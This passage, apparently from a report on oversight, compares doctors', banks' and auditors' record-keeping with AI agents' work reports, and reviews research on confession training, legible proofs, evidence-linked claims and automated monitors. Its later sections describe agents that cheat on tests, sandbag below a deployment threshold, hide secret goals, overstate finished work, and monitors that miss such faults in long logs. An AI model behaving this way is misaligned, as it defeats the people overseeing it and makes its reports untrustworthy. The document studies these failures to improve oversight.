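In January 2021, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance in the US, removed one of the main reasons for long notes. It stopped using the patient's history and physical examination to set the payment for an outpatient visit. Doctors could instead base the payment level on the time they spent or the difficulty of their decisions.

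Doctors changed their billing almost immediately, but not their notes. *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) reports that the share of visits billed at the highest level rose by 1.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 24 percent. Neither the length of notes nor the time doctors spent in the records system changed. Apathy points out that a note is also a legal document and that doctors needed new templates. In an article for Penn LDI, a health policy institute, he added that doctors might need more time to change a writing style developed over years.

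Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023), in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'*, examined 1.7 billion clinical notes for Epic's research arm. Average length rose from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023, while average writing time fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how notes would have changed without the new coding rules. About 40 percent of the clinicians did shorten their notes. Organisations whose notes became shorter had cut back on copying and on tools that insert text automatically.

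Doctors reported more relief from documentation than their recorded time savings would suggest. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 doctors at one medical centre. Of these, 84 percent reported spending less time and effort on the "review of systems", a checklist of symptoms throughout the body. Among the 64 doctors with usable computer records, average documentation time per visit fell only from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes. The doctors who reported the most relief were not those who had saved the most time.

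Maisel and colleagues suggest that the doctors had to think less about satisfying the billing rules. The doctors could also have been repeating what their employer told them about the change in training. But 27 percent said they now spent more effort on the assessment and plan, which the change did not target, so they did not report a general improvement. If the researchers are right, a reporting requirement can distract the writer without adding much measurable time.

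Notes can get shorter when a hospital also changes its own practices. EB Medicine's *Did the New CMS 2023 Documentation Guidelines for Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department that combined later rule changes with new local practices. The average note there fell from 2,067 to 1,195 words, but the time spent writing did not change significantly, so the shorter notes would mainly save readers time.

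These results give deployers reason to check what remains in place after they drop a reporting requirement. If they stop requiring a risk statement but leave the field in the template, agents will probably keep filling it in.

### Alerts that clinicians stop accepting

Hospital software warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of overdue tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians in and around New York. Each typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. The median clinician accepted about 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

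Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit. If the reminders caused this drop, and clinicians accepted 20 percent of them at three per visit, they would accept 14 percent at four and about 10 percent at five.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Reminders accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
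| 2 | 29% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 7% | 0.41 |

After the third reminder, each additional one would reduce the total number of acceptances. This calculation is only an illustration, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not change how many reminders any of them received.

About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point increase in this share was also associated with a 10 percent lower acceptance rate. The number of patients a clinician saw was not associated with acceptance, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. Ancker and colleagues cite another study, however, in which responses to a new alert fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

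Many alerts deserve to be dismissed, so low acceptance does not prove that clinicians missed anything. A clinician may have had a good reason to reject a repeated alert the first time. Still, the results suggest that a reader's response depends on the share of uninformative requests as well as the total number of requests. Turan's model of a reviewer who tires includes the number of requests but not whether the earlier ones were worth reading.

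Surveys about fatigue can mislead. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants felt little fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts. An agent's reviewer who reports no strain may likewise have stopped reading. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that nurses sometimes switch alarms off, and 30 of 48 studies in it found that alerts had mainly negative effects.

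### Defensive filing in banks

American banks must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they suspect certain crimes. Banks and other businesses filed 4.3 million of these reports in 2022 and 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Such growth is weak evidence for the crying-wolf model, in which banks file more reports to protect themselves from fines. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* extended the trend from before the Patriot Act of 2001 to estimate that banks would have filed about 600,000 reports in 2014. They filed 927,000, although the Act had not directly widened the range of activities they had to report. Fear of penalties could explain the difference, but so could better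 detection software or more crime. The earlier trend also covers only about five years, a short basis for a forecast of 2014.

People who work with suspicious activity reports complain of defensive filing. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes it mainly to fear of criticism from bank examiners and quotes an official who has to sort through the reports: "If everything is important, then nothing is important." This testimony is useful on motive, but it does not show what share of reports is defensive.

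Italian data allow a better test because researchers could assess the quality of reports as well as count them. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, including more that mattered to investigators. It also found some signs that inspections made banks try harder and screen transactions better. Pressure from an overseer increased the information in the reports, at least at the levels applied in Italy.

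A reporting system can still become less accurate overall. *From (Possible) Detection to Action* (Nazzari and Aziani, 2025) finds signs of this in Italy as the number of reports surged. About 88 percent of the new criminal proceedings prompted by the reports concerned offences other than money laundering, such as fraud and tax evasion. A report can therefore be useful even if the bank was wrong to suspect money laundering.

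### How many reports anyone uses

Figures on how much investigators use bank filings seem to conflict, partly because some describe investigations and others describe the filings themselves. According to FinCEN, 88.6 percent of the criminal cases that the US tax authority opened in 2025 had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank filing, but only 11.7 percent of its new investigations began with a filing. Investigators seem to use the filings more as an archive to search than as warnings.

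Most suspicious activity reports can go unused even if most investigations use some. FinCEN lists about 20,000 reports from 2025, or 0.4 percent of the year's total, that mentioned subjects of five FBI programmes. The share of useful reports must be higher, because this figure covers only part of one agency's work. But nobody can infer that share from the percentage of investigations with a filing.

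The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* found that a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, among banks that kept track in 2017. The institute represents banks, which want to file less, and the figure leaves out any reports that investigators used without contacting the bank. In FinCEN's own survey, 91 percent of respondents called the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that few users responded. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has recommended making such surveys more reliable.

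GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found a similarly low figure for a different form. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of currency transaction reports through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023. Banks must file one whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks suspicious. Unused reports are therefore evidence that the requirement covers too much, not that banks file defensively.

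The same distinction applies to agents' records. A searchable log takes little of reviewers' time until someone needs it, so its value does not depend on how many lines they read. A justification that a person must read before approving an action takes time whether or not it helps.

### Suggestions that became requirements

US regulators have recently tried to reduce the paperwork. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other agencies told banks that a transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. They also said that banks do not have to document a decision not to file, or conduct a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued. If a bank does document a decision not to file, a short statement will usually be enough.

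None of this changed the law. In 2000, FinCEN had suggested that banks file a new report at least every 90 days when suspicious activity continued, and people gradually came to treat this as a duty to conduct separate reviews. In 2006, it had encouraged banks to write down their reasons for not filing. In remarks quoted in Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, a Treasury official acknowledged that by 2025 banks were complaining of an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for these decisions.

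A company's instructions to its agents can become stricter in a similar way. For example, a manager might suggest that agents explain unusual decisions, and an engineer might then make the explanation a required field, so the agents explain every decision.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader rule that would let banks concentrate on riskier customers and activities, with comments due by June 9. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, regulators would generally reserve major action for "significant or systemic failures" once a bank had set up a proper compliance programme. This would weaken the incentive to over-report in the crying-wolf model, since a single missed report would be less likely to bring a heavy penalty. K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* notes that the proposal does not change the requirements for the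 reports.

Narrower requirements can also deprive investigators of useful information. In 2020, GAO reported FinCEN's estimate that doubling the dollar thresholds for reporting would have cut the number of reports filed in 2018 by 21 percent for suspicious activity and 65 percent for currency. Law enforcement agencies feared that losing this information would harm investigations.

### Safety clutter and the rituals of auditing

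*Safety Clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) defines clutter as procedures, documents and activities in the name of safety that do not make the work safer. Clutter can arise when several forms cover the same hazard, when a rule for dangerous work spreads to harmless work, or when instructions become more detailed than the task needs. Organisations find it easier to add a safety measure than to remove one, because the person who removes it may be held responsible for the next accident.

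The billing company could accumulate clutter in the same way. After the skipped test comes to light, a manager might add a field for reporting skipped tests, which would be useful for code changes. If he then required it for every task, including edits to the staff newsletter, reviewers would learn to ignore it. Rae and colleagues mainly explain how clutter develops, and they don't provide a rate that an overseer could apply to other workplaces.

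More broadly, Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors usually cannot inspect all of an organisation's work, so they check its systems of control and the documents those systems produce. An organisation can then produce paperwork for the auditors while its real work continues much as before, or the need for auditable evidence can start to change the work itself. Power calls audits rituals of verification because they can reassure people even when they reveal little about quality. He offers an interpretation of how auditing spread and does not measure how often audits fail.

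Some inspections affect more than paperwork. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the weeks before and after. Thirty-day mortality was 7.03 percent for inspection weeks and 7.21 percent for the surrounding weeks. The hospitals may have taken more care while inspectors were present, but the improvement did not last. Ghosh's coding agent also cheated less when told in its prompt that there was an observer. Unlike a hospital inspection, that notice can be repeated in every prompt.

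The value of an audit also depends on who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a random sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the random checks achieved on their own.

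"Audit fatigue" usually refers to the weariness of staff at factories or hospitals that must answer many overlapping audits. Complaints and counts of audits can show that answering them is unpopular or expensive, but to show that it lowers quality, researchers would need to compare similar sites that face different numbers of audits.

Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. They found that inspectors cited fewer violations the more inspections they had already done that day, and also when an inspection was likely to make them finish late. Both results support the idea that reviewers have limited time and energy, whether they are checking a restaurant kitchen or an agent's trace.

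### When accountability improves thinking

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychological research on how people reason when they expect to justify themselves. It concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions.

| Condition | More careful thinking | More conformity or self-justification |
|---|---|---|
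| Audience's views | Unknown | Known |
| When the person learns of the audience | Before forming an opinion | After committing to one |
| What the audience judges | How the person decided | How the decision turned out |
| Audience's standing | Well informed, with a legitimate reason to ask | Poorly informed, or without such a reason |

An experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) illustrates the effects of timing and of knowing an audience's views. Participants gave their opinions on controversial political questions. Those who knew the audience's views tended to shift their own toward them, while those who did not considered more sides of the issue. Participants who had already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it.

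Extra effort does not always improve a judgement. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, asked people to predict students' grades from a mix of relevant and irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts made people give less weight to the relevant ones, and this effect was stronger among those who expected to explain their predictions. Asking people to explain their judgements can therefore encourage them to use all the information they are given, including what is irrelevant.

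Later experiments weakened the case for judging people on their process instead of their outcomes. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, found that judging the process led to better predictions when each piece of information had a separate effect, but not when the pieces interacted. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People judged on their accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their reasoning, who nonetheless shared more useful knowledge with others.

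Many deployers put agents in the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock say lead people to conform or justify themselves. The prompt describes what the company wants, and the agent writes its justification after it has acted. But those people care what others think of them, and a model may not respond for the same reason. An experimenter could test whether agents respond as people do by announcing the reviewer either before the agent starts or after it finishes, and by revealing or concealing the reviewer's opinion. If the agent learned of the reviewer only after finishing, the announcement could change its justification but not its work.

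### What carries over to agents

The evidence on the limits of human readers applies most directly to the oversight of AI agents. A clinician who dismisses a repeated reminder and an engineer who approves a familiar command both have to find a rare important item among many unimportant ones. The exact rates do not transfer, because the tasks and the share of important items differ.

Fear of blame does not carry over to agents in the same way, since an agent has no career or licence to protect. But much of the growth in human records does not seem to depend on fear. American doctors earned more for documenting more elements of a visit, their templates filled in text automatically, and people came to treat FinCEN's suggestions as duties. Training scores, templates and prompts can similarly push agents to write more.

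A larger difference between people and agents is how long they take to write. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 16 minutes to write a 642-word note. A colleague reading 240 words a minute can finish it in less than three, so the writer runs out of time long before the reader does. An agent can produce the same note in seconds. If agents attached one to each of 100 changes a day, a reviewer would need about four and a half hours just to read them.

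Copying and templates had already let doctors write longer notes without spending proportionally more time. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* cites research in which American doctors' notes were four times as long as those in comparable countries but took only 25 percent more time.

Making records easier to write does not by itself make them longer. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, clinicians who used AI to draft notes from conversations with patients produced notes that were about 690 characters shorter, after adjustment for differences between visits. The study was not randomised, so the visits may have differed in other ways. The coding agents that Ouatiti and colleagues studied wrote log messages about as long as people's. Easier writing becomes a problem only when agents have some reason to write more, such as a reward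 for detail or a field they cannot leave empty.

In Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs*, a specialist predicts that AI agents will lead to more suspicious activity reports, "not necessarily better and fewer" ones. This would follow from banks' incentives if they still worry more about missing a report than about filing a needless one.

Agents' habits can also spread or disappear faster than doctors' habits. After the billing rule changed, some clinicians shortened their notes and others lengthened them. Copies of one model are likely to share habits, so an update could lengthen the reports of thousands of agents at once. A deployer can remove an instruction from all of them in an afternoon, although this will not undo a habit learned in training.

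Fear of blame can still affect agents' records through the people who set the requirements. Banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so most alerts probably led to no report. A compliance officer who worries about an examiner might want a page of reasons for each decision not to file. Millions of pages would once have been too expensive to request because staff had to write them, but an agent could now write them all.

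## Tests of reports that are shorter, more truthful or easier to check

A remedy for the reporting burden has to save readers time or make reports more reliable. Researchers have tried rewarding models for reporting their own faults, training them to write solutions that are easy to check, linking claims to evidence, and having other models read agents' logs. Most of their tests measure whether a report is accurate, and few measure how much it helps a human reader.

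### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting that it took a shortcut, because penalizing shortcuts can teach it to hide them. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheats and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

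OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have confessed to 91 percent of its violations, and if it had misbehaved in a fifth, to 78 percent. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, for example because an instruction was ambiguous or the model did not notice its mistake.

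A model could also try to fool the reward model that scores confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest confessions will usually get more reward than false ones. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10 percent of the time and a cheat fools the grader 50 percent of the time, so cheating gets more reward on the task. If a false confession would also succeed half the time, an honest one gets more reward on average as long as the reward model accepts it more than half the time. An honest confession should easily meet that condition, because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

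An experiment supports this argument. A model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and a judge that was bad at counting scored its answers. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge accepted more and more of them. The same judge scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

In a January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to state that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. But in most of the apparent failures, the confession was true but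 incomplete, like the Romanian nurse's note. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the threshold.

In many tests, a monitor that read confessions also did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although some of those tests measured the influence of a hint rather than misconduct. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly about what it is asked but not mention problems nobody thought to ask about. In the billing example, the agent would confess to step 31 only if it counted "do not disable tests" among its instructions. A confession that assesses every instruction could itself be long, and neither of OpenAI's posts reports a test with human readers.

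Much simpler training can also make a model more forthcoming. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question and then, when asked, said truthfully whether its answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. They then gave the model tasks with a secret second goal, such as booking only one expensive airline, and told it to keep the goal confidential. The original model always denied having such a goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and wrongly claimed to have one in at most 1 percent of ordinary tasks. Follow-up questions brought out 28 to 100 percent of the secret goal's details, depending on the task.

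The trained model still pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. The goals were also written in its prompt, so it only had to repeat something it could read. A bad habit learned in training may be harder for a model to describe.

Another reason to keep admissions out of the main reward is that penalising them can also penalise honest work. *hacktrace* (2026) tested a training penalty based on a model's self-report of cheating. At one setting, honest solutions that passed the tests lost an average of 0.6 points of reward because the self-reports partly indicated cheating in them too. A penalty based on a detector trained on the model's behaviour barely reduced the reward for honest solutions.

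### A field for unresolved problems

Most deployers cannot train the models they use, but they can add a field to a report template. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested whether a section for open items makes a report more candid. The model gpt-5.6-sol received 100 synthetic agent logs. In each log, a first query returned a result, a broader query never returned anything, and the user then asked a question that only the broader query could answer.

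| Request added to the log | Leaves out the missing data | Mentions it but answers from the old result | Says it cannot answer yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9% | 83% | 8% |
| A form that lists findings | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| A longer form with a section for open items | 70% | 26% | 4% |

An LLM judge sorted the answers. Rocchia agreed with only 11 of the 15 verdicts checked in the last category, so that category is unreliable. The larger differences are clearer. Asking for honesty made the model mention the problem far more often, while the form with open items barely changed the answer.

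The completed longer form noted that the query had not returned in 30 of 100 logs, compared with 6 for the shorter one. In the other 70, the longer form listed nothing as open. In all 30 logs where it noted the problem, the answer already mentioned it, so the longer form never revealed anything that the answer had left out.

In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked the model directly whether any query had failed to return data. It answered yes for all 110 logs, so it was able to detect the problem. Ghosh's coding agents also disclosed their cheating when a prompt asked for anything the user should know. Rocchia studied one model in one situation and also wrote the software that the longer form comes from, so other forms might do better. But an overseer should not treat an empty "open items" field as evidence that nothing is open, particularly when a simple program could search the log for queries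 without results.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A truthful report is of limited use if the reader cannot follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to check. The solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

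The remedy is a game between two models, a prover and a much smaller verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In its helpful role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role, for incorrect ones that it accepts. After each round, a new verifier trains on examples that include the prover's latest misleading solutions, so a solution has to be clear as well as persuasive to succeed.

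Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately, although the only verifier in training was the small model. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler and people caught fewer of them, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed. The method also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. A developer could use this model to train reviewers, or would have to keep it away from users.

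The gain in clarity came with a loss of accuracy, which the researchers call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report a loss of about 20 percentage points, from 80 percent for a model trained only for correctness to 60 percent. They avoided the loss by splitting the work between two models. The solver trains only for correctness, and the translator rewrites each solution for the verifier and must keep the solver's answer.

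In Kim and Lee's tests, the solver answered 57.0 percent of problems correctly and the translator 56.9 percent. A single prover trained in the ordinary game answered 22.3 percent correctly, perhaps partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The translations generally became shorter and better organised over the rounds. Kim and Lee used small, older models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

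A company could divide an agent's work in the same way, with one model fixing the program and another writing the report. However, the translator only has to support the solver's answer, not describe how the solver found it. It could write a clear and valid argument that the new due dates are right without mentioning the skipped test. The training also requires problems with known answers, which developers rarely have for an agent's everyday tasks.

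### Claims with evidence attached

Agents often report their work inaccurately. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the session records. They found that 37 percent of the reports contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported. Gong and colleagues found far fewer mismatches in pull request descriptions, but they looked only for clear ones.

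In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69 percent overstated what the agent had achieved, though the agent had often done some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

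One way to make a report easier to check is to link each claim to its source. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside a coding agent and turns the agent's log into a graph. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report, follow a link to the command or file that supports it, and open the original output. Fixed rules extract the individual records, but a model decides how to group and link them, so a wrong link could mislead a reviewer who never opens the source. The paper illustrates the program with two case studies.

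*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks the links automatically. Each claim must include the location of its evidence. If the claim is exact, such as a savings goal of $20,000, the system compares it with the stored value. If it requires interpretation, a model given only the claim and the cited passage checks whether the passage supports it. The system rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve.

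These checks apply only to the claims in a report, so they can miss omissions. The statement that all tests pass could link to the last test run, which showed no failures even though one test was skipped. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that a verifier also needs a list, fixed in advance, of everything that should have a result. If the billing company's software had recorded the names of all the tests before the agent started, the skipped test would have appeared as an entry without a result. In a small trial with 30 transactions, the method distinguished complete from missing evidence.

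### When a model reads the log

The length of a log may still matter when a model reads it, even though models read quickly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that in 72 percent, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure. In 88 percent of the runs with such evidence, no agent acted on it.

Automated readers can perform well if they are told what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a set of reports and the records behind them. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the model caught 60 percent of those the researchers had identified. With instructions based on common kinds of false claim, it caught 87 percent and raised fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that, of about 480 unfaithful claims, it missed roughly 195 with the plain request and 63 with the better instructions.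 The researchers wrote both the instructions and the labels used to score the model, so its score might be lower against another team's labels.

Models also have trouble finding evidence in long records. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, took 100 coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent decided. They removed the objection and everything after it, then asked models to find the decision and cite the evidence. Three models cited at least one correct passage in an average of 67 percent of sessions in the shortest third and 42 percent in the longest third.

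Sorting each record into linked groups of requests, actions and responses raised the figure for the longest sessions to 53 percent. Even with this sorting, the best of eight models cited a correct passage in only 61 percent of all sessions. Sun and colleagues did not vary the length of the same session, so the longer sessions may also have been harder for reasons other than length. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict this.

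A model can also detect a problem and have nowhere to report it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated judge with full human review of an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the automated check that could block a faulty version failed none of the conversations. In a later set of 220, the judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. The judge's form had scores for understanding the customer, tone and personalisation, but none for mistakes with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The judge recorded 113 of 114 such mistakes as problems of tone, and the check that could block a version did not use those scores.

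Someone therefore has to check the automated reader for both false alarms and misses. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for agents that reach an answer without doing the work. People reviewed all 63 runs it had flagged for two of the models and agreed each time. To look for misses, the researchers took runs that the detector had cleared and inserted the correct answer without any work to support it. The detector caught 36 of these 38 runs. It also flagged 2 of 45 runs in which executed code had produced the inserted value. Planted cases are probably easier to catch than a capable agent's cheating, but reviewing only the flagged runs would not have revealed any misses.

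### One reviewer's day

A simple calculation, using assumed figures, shows when short reports help a human reviewer. A reviewer receives 60 records a day, each 3,000 words long. Three of them are false, meaning they hide a fault serious enough for her to reject the work. She reads 240 words a minute and always recognises a false record if she reads it in full. She has four hours, but reading everything would take 12.5.

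In four hours she can read 19 records. If she picks them at random, the chance that she misses all three false ones is

(41/60) × (40/59) × (39/58) = 0.31,

so she finds at least one 69 percent of the time.

Now suppose that each record comes with a 200-word report. Reading all 60 reports takes 50 minutes and leaves time for 15 full records. If the reports reveal nothing, those 15 records give her only a 59 percent chance of finding a false one, so the reports have made her worse at her job. If each report on a false record exposes it with probability q, independently of the others, her chance of missing all three is

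0.415 × (1 − q)³.

This equals 0.31 when q is about 9 percent, so the short reports are worth reading only if they expose more than about 9 percent of false records. Using the average number of false records she finds gives almost the same threshold.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Share of false records the reports must expose |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Reports have 100 words | 5% |
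| Reports have 400 words | 17% |
| Records have 6,000 words | 4% |
| The reviewer has eight hours | 16% |
| A full reading catches only half of the false records | 4% |
| Reports cast doubt on five sound records, which she then reads in full | 17% |
| Reports expose either all three false records or none | 25% |

Short reports are most useful when full records are long or hard to judge. The threshold is too high because it assumes that someone reading a full record catches every fault, whereas the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed more than half of the silent defects. The last row of the table matters if the same model writes every report, since its copies may all hide the same kind of fault. The reviewer would still find as many false records on average, but there would be more days when she found none.

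Agents that receive no special training seem to disclose problems more than 9 percent of the time in some settings. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents that cheated on impossible coding tasks clearly explained the conflict to the user in 72 of 264 cases, or 27 percent. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents set off a hidden security problem in 62 trials, and their final reports mentioned it in 13, or 21 percent. Some of those reports falsely denied that the harmful code had run. But in the full records, agents expressed awareness of a risk in 74 percent of the trials.

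An admission exposes a false record only if the reviewer notices it. At a disclosure rate of 27 percent, she would have to notice a third of the admissions for the reports to be worth her time, and at 21 percent, a little under half. She would probably notice enough of them if they were stated plainly near the top of the report, but might not if they were caveats in the last sentence. In Rocchia's experiment, most of the answers that mentioned the missing data did so only as a caveat.

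Shortening reports with a length penalty in training may remove the doubts that would have exposed a false record, as Lamparth and colleagues' experiment suggests. A 200-word limit that reserves the first lines for skipped checks, failed steps and departures from the plan would be safer, especially if software, rather than the agent, filled in those lines from the log. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned trace display that relied on the agent's own account, readers became more confident in wrong results.

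An automated reader could read the reports first, but it might not reduce her work. If 37 percent of the 60 reports contained an unfaithful claim, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, a perfect detector would flag about 22 of them, more than the 19 records she has time to read in full. She would need the detector to point to each disputed claim and its evidence, and to rank the claims by the harm they could do.

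Whichever method she uses, she should choose some of her full readings at random, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues recommend audits that do not depend on the report. She can also learn from those readings how many false records the short reports fail to expose, but only slowly. With 15 random readings a day, she would come across about three false records every four days and would need more than ten working weeks to collect 40. She would find out much sooner by planting known false records among the 60.
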